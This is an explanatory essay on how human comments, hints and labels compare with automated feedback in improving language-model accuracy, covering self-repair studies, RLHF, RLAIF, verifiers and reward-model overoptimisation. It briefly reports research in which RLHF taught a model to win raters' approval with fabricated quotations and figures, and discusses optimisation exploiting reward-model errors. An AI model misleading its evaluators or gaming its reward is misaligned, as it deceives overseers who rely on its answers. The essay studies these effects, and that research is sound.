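# Human feedback and light human guidance as sources of accuracy in language models, and whether they can be automated

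## What human guidance is and what could replace it

Human guidance is any input from a person that aims to improve a language model's output, whether it comes during a task, before it or through training. People can comment on the model's answers, give it advice, write instructions for it, or judge outputs that developers then use to train it. Such guidance can often make the output more accurate. It counts as light when the person contributes only a little to a task, from a one-line hint to a few minutes of comments, and the model does the rest. Automated feedback comes from a model or some other program instead. It is usually far cheaper, so it matters how much of the gain in accuracy depends on the human.

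### One failing program, four kinds of help

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model writes one that sorts the list and returns the middle element. On the list 1, 3, 5 it correctly returns 3. On 1, 2, 3, 4 it also returns 3, but the right answer is 2.5, because the median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two. The function fails its unit tests, which are small automatic checks that run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct answers.

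A person could read the failed program and comment that it should average the two middle values when the length is even. Much of this can be automated. The test suite already shows that the program returned 3 instead of 2.5, and a language model can turn that result into an explanation. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied this process in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*. One model writes the program, an execution engine runs the tests and returns an error message, a feedback model explains why the code failed, and the first model writes a repair. In one of their experiments, human programmers wrote the explanations instead. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) lists people, tools, other models and the answering model itself as sources of feedback.

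The same person could instead have put a hint in the prompt beforehand, such as a reminder about lists of even length. Writing a hint takes more foresight than writing a comment, because there is no mistake to look at yet. Models can write hints too. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the company Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5 with the help of a judge model, a language model instructed to grade or compare outputs. The judge checked records of the coding model's work against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint wherever it found one of them. Training then moved the model's behaviour without the hint closer to its behaviour with it. Part of the advice was therefore already in the list before the judge read any code.

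A user who needs many numerical functions would do better to write the advice down once, in a reusable file of instructions called a skill file. The instructions would be to check every function on an empty list, a single value and an even number of values. The automated version is a skill file that a model writes for itself.

Finally, a person can label outputs for later training rather than help with the current program. The label can record which of two programs is better (a preference label) or whether one program is right. A judge model can supply either kind. A verifier, a procedure that checks an output against a fixed standard, can also label a program right or wrong. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives a minimal verifier for code that runs the program against its tests and returns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. A person may still have written those tests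 by hand, in which case the automation consists of reusing that person's judgement thousands of times.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its tokens. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to make the actual next token as probable as possible throughout a huge body of text, mostly from the web.

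That objective has nothing to do with answering questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, which was prompted with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush and then moved on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training of the kind described below, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models produced the right name, and the further training changed what came after it.

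To generate text, the software draws a next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore yield a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, so trying again is itself a source of accuracy. If a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Researchers call the probability that at least one of k attempts passes pass@k. A comment on a failed program is always followed by another attempt, and some of the improvement may come from that attempt alone.

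An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. When the model's output contains a tool call, such as a command to run a file or search the web, the surrounding program runs the call, adds the result to the text the model reads, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an output with no tool call, which is the final answer. An agent working on the median function could run the tests, find the 3 that should be 2.5, and rewrite the program before the user sees anything. A person who comments on an agent's work is therefore often adding to automated feedback the agent has already used.

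### RLHF and RLAIF

Comments, hints and skill files normally leave the model's parameters unchanged, whereas developers use labels to change them. The best-known way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert traces the standard procedure to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. Developers first train the pretrained model on example questions and answers, so that it answers questions instead of continuing the text. RLHF itself then takes three steps.

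1. Collect preference labels. The model generates two answers to a prompt and a person records which is better, over many prompts and many people.
2. Fit a reward model. This is usually a language model with a modified final layer, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score.
3. Train against it. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

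The link between scores and labels in step 2 is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the correct median program scores 2 and the faulty one scores 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that the correct program wins 73% of such comparisons. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. During fitting, the penalty for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the correct program and 1.31 if they chose the faulty one, and the fitting procedure adjusts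 the scores to reduce this penalty. The formula doesn't include correctness, so if labellers consistently pick faulty programs with tidy comments, tidy comments will earn high scores.

Developers limit step 3 for the same reason. The reward model only approximates people's judgments, and strong optimisation will exploit its errors. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from their starting values.

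Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) changes step 1. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads the two candidate answers, and the probabilities it gives to the tokens "1" and "2" become the label, for instance 0.6 and 0.4. Because the order of the candidates can sway the model, the researchers queried it twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Reward model training and reinforcement learning then proceed much as before. In a variant called direct-RLAIF, they also dropped the reward model and had the language model rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training.

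Labels from a model are attractive because they cost much less than human ones. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs roughly a dollar or more, and a label from a leading model less than a cent. People still write the judge's instructions, and in Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method that introduced the term RLAIF, the judge compares answers using principles that people wrote. This reduces the human input from many thousands of judgements to about a page of text.

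### Accuracy and win rate

Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the output is correct by a standard independent of people's preferences. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one system's output to another's, so 50% means a tie. Some requests can only be judged by preference. For example, Lambert prints two poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, and no answer key could settle which is better. By contrast, anyone can check the median function by running it against known answers. The difficult cases are those where a right answer exists but the judge cannot easily see it.

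*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) gives an example. The question, about a long passage on open-access journals, was whether redirecting funds would improve the publications overall or bring publishers more money. Both before and after RLHF, the model wrongly answered that it would bring publishers more money. Before RLHF, it supported this answer with vague general reasoning. After RLHF, it used apparent quotations and figures for the gain to the British and American economies, which the researchers classed as fabricated. Raters had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. One agreed with the answer, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

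Both outputs are wrong, so neither is more accurate. A hurried rater choosing between them would probably take the one with the statistics, although Wen and colleagues measured approval of single answers, not choices between pairs. Across their experiments, RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised correctness.

Win rate and accuracy can differ widely. Suppose an old and a new system answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly, but raters prefer the new one on 70 questions because it writes better prose. The new system has a 70% win rate but is no more accurate than the old one. A win rate is evidence about accuracy only to the extent that the judges could tell right answers from wrong ones and had time to do so.

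### What a fair comparison holds equal

A study may find that human comments help more than automated ones for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. A fair comparison needs the same number of attempts, the same access to solutions or grading criteria, and the same tasks for both.

The number of attempts is the first thing to match, because sampling more programs raises accuracy even without repair. Olausson and colleagues therefore compared repair with a baseline that had the same total number of programs, all generated from scratch. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, GPT-4 with ten initial programs and one repair of each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Both setups would have seemed successful if the repaired programs had been compared only with the failed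 originals.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) added a placebo: generic remarks laid out like real feedback. The study took 290 cases in which none of eight earlier programs by a small code model had passed the tests, and allowed four new attempts under each condition. Starting afresh with no feedback solved 26 cases, and so did showing the model its failed program with facts from running it. Showing the failed program alone solved 18 fewer, and showing it with the generic remarks solved 15 fewer. The facts therefore helped more than the placebo, but the failed program and facts together did no better than starting afresh. The models had only 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the advantage of facts over generic remarks reversed in a small separate sample, so the numbers should not be applied to large models, although the same design can be used to test them.

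Giving each method the same number of attempts also doesn't quite equalize the resources used, because models use tokens to generate comments and people take minutes to write them. Olausson and colleagues repeated their analysis of self-repair measuring by tokens and saw the same overall trends, but they did not record how long their human participants took.

Access to the answer can distort a comparison even more. According to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), some earlier reports of models correcting their own reasoning had relied on oracle labels, so the known answer guided the correction. Without those labels, the same techniques lowered accuracy. On a question with two options, for example, "wrong, try again" gives the answer away. A person who has read the reference solution, or the rubric (the list of criteria a grader will apply), is in the same position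 as the oracle. Comparing that person with a model that has read neither measures the value of that information. This may be useful to know, since people at work often have information that the model lacks, but it doesn't show whether a model with the same documents could have written the same comment.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) therefore includes a checklist for self-correction studies that calls for avoiding ground-truth answers and comparing against strong baselines that use a similar amount of computation. İşcan guards against a related leak by counting a program as a success only if it also passes hidden tests that never appear in the prompt.

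A comparison of human and automated comments has to use the same failures for both, because the difficulty of the tasks alone can outweigh any effect of the feedback's source. Olausson and colleagues found that when GPT-4 repaired programs with the help of its own explanations, 43% of the repairs passed on introductory problems and 4% on competition problems. Two studies of the same feedback could therefore report success rates that differ tenfold. The selection of tasks also matters. The 290 cases in İşcan are ones on which the model had already failed eight times, so a success rate measured on them is not comparable to one from a full benchmark.

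## What theory says about when feedback can raise accuracy

Feedback on an answer can supply information the model lacks, point out an error, or set a direction for the next attempt. A machine needs something different for each, so it may be able to replace only part of a person's comment.

Take the median function again. Suppose the user's company wants the lower of the two middle values for lists of even length, because the result must be a price that someone actually paid. The prompt doesn't mention this. A person who points it out supplies information that no amount of reasoning would have produced. A machine could supply it only by reading the company's record of the rule or by asking someone.

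Detecting an error takes less knowledge than correcting it. Someone can notice that the function wrongly returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 without knowing how to fix it. To detect errors, a machine needs a check whose results correlate with correctness, such as the unit tests.

Choosing a direction means picking among next steps, for example keeping the sorting and changing the last line instead of starting again. To do this, a machine would have to rank unfinished attempts by their chance of success. Such a ranking is harder to check, because the value of a step may become clear only when the work is finished. This delay hardly matters in a five-line function, but in a long proof a wrong early choice can waste all the work that follows.

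One comment often does several of these jobs. "Average the two middle values when the length is even" reveals an error, locates it and states the fix. A study that compares such a comment with no comment cannot show which part helped.

### Choosing between two answers

Error detection is the easiest of the three to put into numbers. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and gives two independent answers to each question. Both are right with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, both are wrong with probability 0.36, and exactly one is right with probability 0.48. A judge then chooses one answer. The choice matters only when exactly one is right, and if the judge picks it with probability q, then

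accuracy = 0.16 + 0.48q

A judge who guesses (q = 0.5) leaves accuracy at 40%. At q = 0.75 it rises to 52%, and a perfect judge reaches 64%, because in the other 36% of cases there is no right answer to pick. A judge who falls for confident prose could have a q of 0.25, which would lower accuracy to 28%. The gain depends on q, whether the judge is a person or a model, so a person is worth the extra cost only if their q is higher than the available model's.

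The example assumes that the two answers are independent and that every question is equally hard. If the model instead always answers the same 40% of questions correctly and always fails on the rest, its average accuracy is unchanged, but its two answers to any question are either both right or both wrong. Even a perfect judge can't raise accuracy by choosing between them. Real models fall between these two cases. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average competition problem from the MATH dataset on 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

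Iyengar also gives an exact formula for more than two answers. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, τ the probability that the judge accepts a right answer, and f the probability that the judge accepts a wrong one. The system generates N answers and submits a random one of those that the judge accepts, or nothing if the judge rejects them all. Write a = τp for the probability that an answer is both right and accepted, and s = τp + f(1 − p) for the probability that it is accepted at all. For questions of equal difficulty, the probability of submitting a right answer is

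S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

With p = 0.4, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.3, this gives an accuracy of 36% for one answer, 53% for two and 67% for ten. Accuracy then stops rising because its limit, a/s, is 67%. Cutting f to 0.1 would raise this limit to 86%, but extra samples cannot raise it. The 36% for a single answer is lower than the 40% without a judge because the judge sometimes rejects a right answer and there is no other answer to submit. Iyengar found the same effect with a software agent working on real bug reports, where filtering single attempts through a model's verdict lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

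A model can generate a right answer to many more problems than a selection method gets right. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made many attempts at each MATH problem, at least one attempt was right on 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only about 43%. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) attributes shortfalls in selection to what the generator covers and which errors the verifier makes.

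Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In data Iyengar analysed from eight model judges, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a subset of the same problems, were accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one changed accuracy there by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it added up to 4.8 points. A human judge who is no more accurate overall than the models could still improve accuracy more than a ninth model verdict would, by making different mistakes.

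### Why checking can be easier than producing

Selection is useful only when judging an answer is easier than producing one, which is often the case. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by reading its rows, columns and boxes, but filling one in takes search. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have a fast method for checking a solution but none for finding one.

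Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this difference into something measurable, the generation-verification gap. For a generator f and a verifier g it is

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

where J is the average score, here accuracy, and reweighting means dropping or downweighting the answers that the verifier scores badly. In the two-answer example the corresponding quantity is 0.48(q − 0.5). A model can improve by training on its own filtered answers if three conditions hold: the answers vary in quality, the verifier can tell good from bad, and training faithfully reproduces the filtered mixture.

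A problem that is easy to check in theory may still be hard for a particular model to check. The 72-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of four-by-four sudokus, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 percentage points. The 7-billion version solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. When Song and colleagues used one model to generate answers and another to check them, filtering helped more with a stronger checker and less with a stronger generator, whose errors were harder to spot. Human checkers probably face the same problem as models improve. Fixed tests also face it. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs passing a standard test suite rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

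On a set of factual questions, Song and colleagues found gaps below one point for every model size. They reasoned that a model either met the fact in training or did not, so checking adds little. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, revise this explanation. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and the models learned to recognise each fact before they could produce it. More repetition usually closed the gap. For real facts, the gap appeared when web coverage was moderate. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, yet it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If it were given one of each and tossed a coin whenever it accepted both or neither, its q would be 0.84.

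These results may be compatible, because Song and colleagues had models check their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidates from outside. A model's own wrong answer is one it already found plausible, so it should be harder to reject. If so, a model may judge a claim from elsewhere more accurately than its own.

The gap may also explain why reward models are useful in training. Developers who have preference labels can skip the reward model and train the language model on the labels directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that both methods give the same result under idealised conditions. But in their summarisation experiments, using a reward model worked better, with the same labels and starting model. They argue that the rule for recognising a good summary is simpler than the procedure for writing one, so a model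 can learn the rule from fewer labels. Reinforcement learning then searches only among language models that are optimal for some simple rule.

This explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as complex as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested that prediction. With two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, the advantage fell to at most about one point of win rate. It disappeared when the reward measured word overlap with a reference summary, because a reward model could compute that only by storing the references. Most of their results are win rates judged by GPT-4o, so they show that a limited number of judgements is more useful when used to train a reward model, but not that the summaries became more accurate.

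### Whether a model can learn from its own judgement

A model that judges its own answers brings in nothing from outside, so it is not obvious why this should make it more accurate. The formal version of the objection uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem by which processing a variable cannot increase what it reveals about something else. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies it to models that train on their own output. Let X be the capability the model is meant to acquire, P the model's current parameters, and Q the training data it generates from them. Then

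I(X; Q) ≤ I(X; P)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The generated data cannot contain more about the target than the parameters already did. External data or checks against known answers escape this bound.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the inequality but argue that the gain comes from computation. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 40% and each of three wrong answers with probability 20%. A single sample is right 40% of the time, but the most common answer among a hundred samples is almost always right. The extra samples add no outside information and only help identify the answer the model already made most probable. If a single wrong answer had the other 60%, the same procedure would almost always return that wrong answer, so the method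 works only where the model gives the right answer a higher probability than any wrong one.

Huang and colleagues call this process sharpening. Finding the most probable long answer can require an infeasible search, even though a model can easily compute the probability of any given answer. This difficulty is easy to miss when answers are short. In their experiments, drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat the usual method of taking the most probable token at each step. Training can then build the improvement into the model, and much label-free training relies on this mechanism. The simplest version requires the original model to produce good answers often enough for sampling to find them.

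There is also more direct evidence that models encode knowledge they don't express. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared scores computed from a model's internal state with scores based on its observable behaviour. Across three models, the internal scores revealed 40% more factual knowledge on average.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as information. The clues of a sudoku determine its solution, so in the standard sense the completed grid adds no information, but it is useful to someone who couldn't solve the puzzle. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that the standard measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and proposes a measure for observers with limited computing power, for whom computation can create usable information. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly distinguishes more search, which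 improves access to what fixed data already imply, from observation and independent verification, which add new data.

A model working without outside input therefore cannot produce the company's rule about medians, but it could produce the reminder that lists can have even length, since any competent coding model encodes that fact. Unit tests provide both computation, by running the program, and outside information, in the expected results.

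Self-judgement also stops helping eventually. Song and colleagues found that repeated self-training almost completely closed the gap after two or three rounds, at every model size they tried. The models' answers also became less varied, and fewer questions had at least one correct answer among many attempts. The models had probably settled on wrong answers to some questions, which further self-judging would only reinforce.

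### Optimising too hard against a reward model

An imperfect reward model can be useful for choosing between two answers but unreliable for choosing among ten thousand, because the more candidates it scores, the more likely it is that the top score results from an error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell.

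They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The gold score followed a different curve for each:

R_bon(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon d)

R_RL(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL log d)

- R is the average gold score, measured from the starting model, so R(0) = 0.
- d is the distance from the starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers from the optimised model, of the natural logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one.
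- α and β are constants fitted to the data, with separate values for each method. α governs the initial gain and β how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both can depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it.

For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d, the square root of this, is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 1 when d = 2, or roughly 150 answers. At 60,000 answers it has fallen to 0.66, although the proxy score of the chosen answers is higher than ever. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), but its formula does not hold very close to d = 0, where the slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement, so the same d does not mean the same amount of optimisation in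 both methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the second curve also fits the win rates of language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Accuracy falls with best-of-n but only levels off in Iyengar's formula because the two use different selection rules. A random choice among accepted answers, as in Iyengar's formula, has the average reliability of all accepted answers, while best-of-n depends on the reliability of the very highest scores. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher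 after length has stopped helping.

Larger proxies and more labels both reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had only the same effect as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings. Fresh labels look more promising. If developers split the same total distance into k rounds and train a new reward model on new labels in each, the formula predicts an extra gain of β_RL d log k, assuming the constants stay the same across rounds. The new labels don't have to come from people, but the calculation assumes they are as good as the original ones.

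The gold model was right by definition in this experiment, so these curves leave out the errors that human labellers make, including when a trained model misleads them.

### Which reward errors do harm

A reward model's accuracy is usually measured as the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly, which treats every mistake as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some mistakes do no harm and others even speed up training. Their argument starts from how reinforcement learning moves probability between answers. In the simplest case, the push on an answer is

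(its current probability) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the right answer earns a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the model currently produces them with probabilities of 1%, 10% and 89%. The average reward is −0.8. Training pushes the model toward an answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The push is 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018 for the right answer and 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.16 for the mediocre one, about nine times as strong. The model therefore concentrates on the mediocre answer. Once it produces little else, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the pushes almost vanish. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay in learning the right answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer starts out rare enough.

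A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a reward of −1 would help by keeping training from stalling on that answer. Errors are usually harmless if they affect answers the model hardly ever produces, or if the mistaken reward is still below the average. The familiar harmful error is a top score for a bad answer, but a middling score can also do damage if the model produces that answer often, because training may stall there.

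The proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt and exact calculations of each update, so the researchers also tested the idea by training four real language models with 13 reward models each. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore mistakes likely to be harmless. The adjusted measure was typically better at predicting which reward model would produce the most improvement, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A person and a model could therefore rank equally many pairs correctly and still produce reward models of very different value, depending on which pairs each got wrong.

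The theory is also relevant to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints at once. One example of a constraint was starting the response with a verb. One scheme gave half a point per constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start of training, partial credit could teach it only that one, while the stricter scheme could teach both. When the model was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint at the start, both schemes tended to work well.

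## Experiments with human comments on failed answers

Researchers can measure the value of a human comment by having people and a model comment separately on the same failed answer, then counting how often the original model succeeds with each comment. Olausson and colleagues did this in their work on self-repair. Most other experiments changed something besides who wrote the comment, usually by giving the commenter the solution.

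### People and GPT-4 comment on the same failed programs

Olausson's team chose 20 APPS tasks: 14 introductory, three at interview level and three from competitions. For each task they took two GPT-4 programs that had failed the tests. Fifteen graduate students and one professional machine learning engineer explained in their own words what was wrong with them. Each person spent about an hour on five programs, so each of the 40 programs received two human comments. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote two comments on each program. It then wrote 25 repairs for every comment, human or GPT-4, making 4,000 in all.

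The share of repairs that passed all the tests rose from 33.3% with GPT-4's own comments to 52.6% with human comments. It rose from 43% to 62% on introductory tasks, from 19% to 46% on interview tasks and from 4% to 15% on competition tasks, although the competition figures come from only six programs.

The researchers also read all 160 comments and sorted them by kind. A comment can count in more than one row.

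| Kind of comment | Human, of 80 | GPT-4, of 80 | An example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously inaccurate | 7 | 32 | GPT-4, on a vote counter that demanded more than half the votes when the most votes should have been enough: accept exactly half as well |
| Proposes a small change | 42 | 54 | GPT-4, on a program that drew a square on the wrong side of a line: swap two signs |
| Proposes a large change | 23 | 18 | A person, on a program that found a cheap route between two armies when the task was to block every route: probably use a minimum-cut algorithm |
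| Contains code | 2 | 0 | A person, on a program that counts the days until next Sunday: if the result is 0, set it to 7 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7 | 0 | The same person, on the two armies: the program appears to be measuring a distance |

The zero for code means little, because the researchers had removed the code from GPT-4's comments. People made mistakes too. One person advised starting a search for the smallest difference at negative infinity, so no difference found later could replace it.

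People seem to do better than GPT-4 mostly because they diagnose the error correctly more often. Olausson and colleagues also credit people with a greater ability to propose large changes, but once the obviously wrong comments are excluded, 29% of the human comments and 27% of GPT-4's propose large changes.

The advantage of human comments looks smaller when programs are counted instead of repairs. With human comments, at least one of the 50 repairs passed for 30 of the 40 programs, compared with 24 with GPT-4's comments. A user who has a test suite and can generate 50 repairs per program would therefore get 25% more working programs from human comments, not 58% more. Nine programs had no passing repair with either kind of comment. The sample is also small, so a few tasks can strongly affect the results. Two of the 20 tasks account for 38% of the human lead in passing repairs.

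The participants also had more to work with than GPT-4 did. Both had the error message, but the participants saw two of GPT-4's comments on each program as well, and the instructions let them run the code and search online. The experiment therefore compares GPT-4 alone with people who could build on GPT-4's diagnosis and test their own.

Comments from a stronger model also helped. When GPT-3.5 repaired its APPS programs using its own comments, 4.7% of the repairs passed, compared with 11.5% when GPT-4 wrote the comments. On HumanEval, an easier set of programming problems, the rate for Code Llama, a smaller open model, rose from 9% with its own comments to 20% with GPT-3.5's and 39% with GPT-4's. These gains are proportionally larger than the one from human comments. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the study, so only people could give it better comments than its own. The factor of 1.58 compares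 graduate students' comments with those of a model from March 2023, and a stronger model might have closed some or all of the gap.

Training a model to write comments was less successful at the time. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to criticise GPT-3's outputs, rewarding it when GPT-3's revision came closer to a reference answer. On planning everyday activities, such as putting soap in a dishwasher, the revisions scored 22 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference plans, compared with 16 when GPT-3 received only an instruction to improve its answer and 41 when it received human comments. Word overlap doesn't measure accuracy, however, and a human comment that names the missing step raises the overlap almost automatically. On sorting words alphabetically, where an answer is either right or wrong, accuracy was 66.1% with the trained model's comments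 and 65.9% with only the instruction. It was 75.9% with reference comments, but a program had written those.

### Tutors and guides who know the answer

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, let people hold a whole conversation with the model. They collected 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, of which GPT-4 solved 8.7% on a single attempt. Their best automated method raised this to 20.2% by showing the model similar problems with solutions and letting it revise its program after a run on the sample tests. For the conversations, they picked 15 problems that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 had solved with any of the automated methods. Thirteen of these were from the easiest tier.

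The tutors had the solutions and followed written rules. They could mention general concepts or data structures, walk through a sample input, and say briefly and in general terms where the code went wrong. They could not give the correct algorithm, point to the faulty lines, or explain the problem or the model's misunderstanding of it. The model had up to three attempts per problem. In each attempt it could write up to five programs, only one of which ran on the tests.

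GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 problems and GPT-3.5 solved none. On one problem, GPT-4 found the right strategy after a tutor told it not to use a heap, a data structure for retrieving the smallest item quickly. On another, the tutor asked whether the order of some cows could give the number of steps directly, and GPT-4 replaced a slow simulation with a count. GPT-3.5 responded to similar remarks with unrelated fixes.

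GPT-4 probably gained more from the comments because it could do more of the work itself. Once a tutor had steered it away from the wrong algorithm, it could write the right one, so a few words were enough. GPT-3.5 could not turn a general remark into an algorithm, but it could borrow from a finished solution. Adding a similar solved problem to its prompt raised the share of all the olympiad problems it solved from 0.6% to 5.5%.

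Steering of this kind is easy for someone who has read the solution. To say "Don't use a heap" with confidence, a tutor has to know that a heap won't solve the problem, and these tutors could learn that from the answer. Theory suggests that this kind of judgment, ranking unfinished attempts, is the hardest to automate. The tutors could also tell which of the five drafts should get the single test run, while the automated methods had only the results on the sample tests. Some of the help was also more specific than the rules seem to allow. On one problem, GPT-4 succeeded after a tutor told it that each move starts from the initial position, not the current one.

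The experiment shows that GPT-4 often needed only a few remarks to write a correct program, but not that the remarks had to come from a person. To test that, Shi and colleagues would have had to ask a model to comment on the same solutions under the same rules. They would also have needed a baseline in which GPT-4 made as many attempts without comments, because they chose problems it had already failed, and it might have solved some of them by trying again.

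*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trainee-Bench, a simulated office where an agent works as an intern and has to find what it needs by reading files and asking simulated colleagues. The score is the share of checkpoints the agent passes. On a selection of hard tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.24 alone and 0.83 with human clues that became more revealing in stages. Repeated rounds of learning from its own experience added only 0.04.

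Fu and colleagues describe two tasks in detail, including what the clues contained. In one, the agent had to choose advertising channels within a budget, using a map of where potential customers lived.

- Without clues it scored 0.31.
- With the correct population figures, which it had misread from the map, it scored 0.62.
- With advice to treat the task as a knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable set of items that fits a limit, it scored 0.85.
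- With both clues it scored 1.00.

The population figures are part of the answer, so much of this gain comes from information rather than skilful commenting. The score also does not measure accuracy, since it was 0.85 when the agent was still using its own wrong figures and its final plan was wrong.

The other task was to plan a team event. The agent scored 0.17 alone and 0.72 once it had the valid dates and the data files. Two further clues, on which data to use and how to search for the best date, did not change the score because the agent kept getting the calculations wrong. A calculator or a more careful model would have helped more than further advice.

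In a separate test, the agent received automatic notes on the checkpoints it had missed, then faced the same types of task with new inputs. GPT-4o's score rose by 0.04 on hard tasks but fell by 0.11 on easy ones. Fu and colleagues explain that the agent often failed at a different checkpoint the next time, so the old lesson did not apply. The 0.04 gain is not a fair measure of what automated feedback could do, because no model with access to the same facts as the human clue writers wrote clues. Newer models also need fewer clues. On the benchmark's full set of hard tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.56 without help, compared with 0.19 for GPT-4o.

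### Correct comments that don't help

In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 mini read each of a solver model's failed attempts together with the right answer and, where one existed, the full worked solution. It then explained the mistake, and software masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The solver could try again for up to ten rounds.

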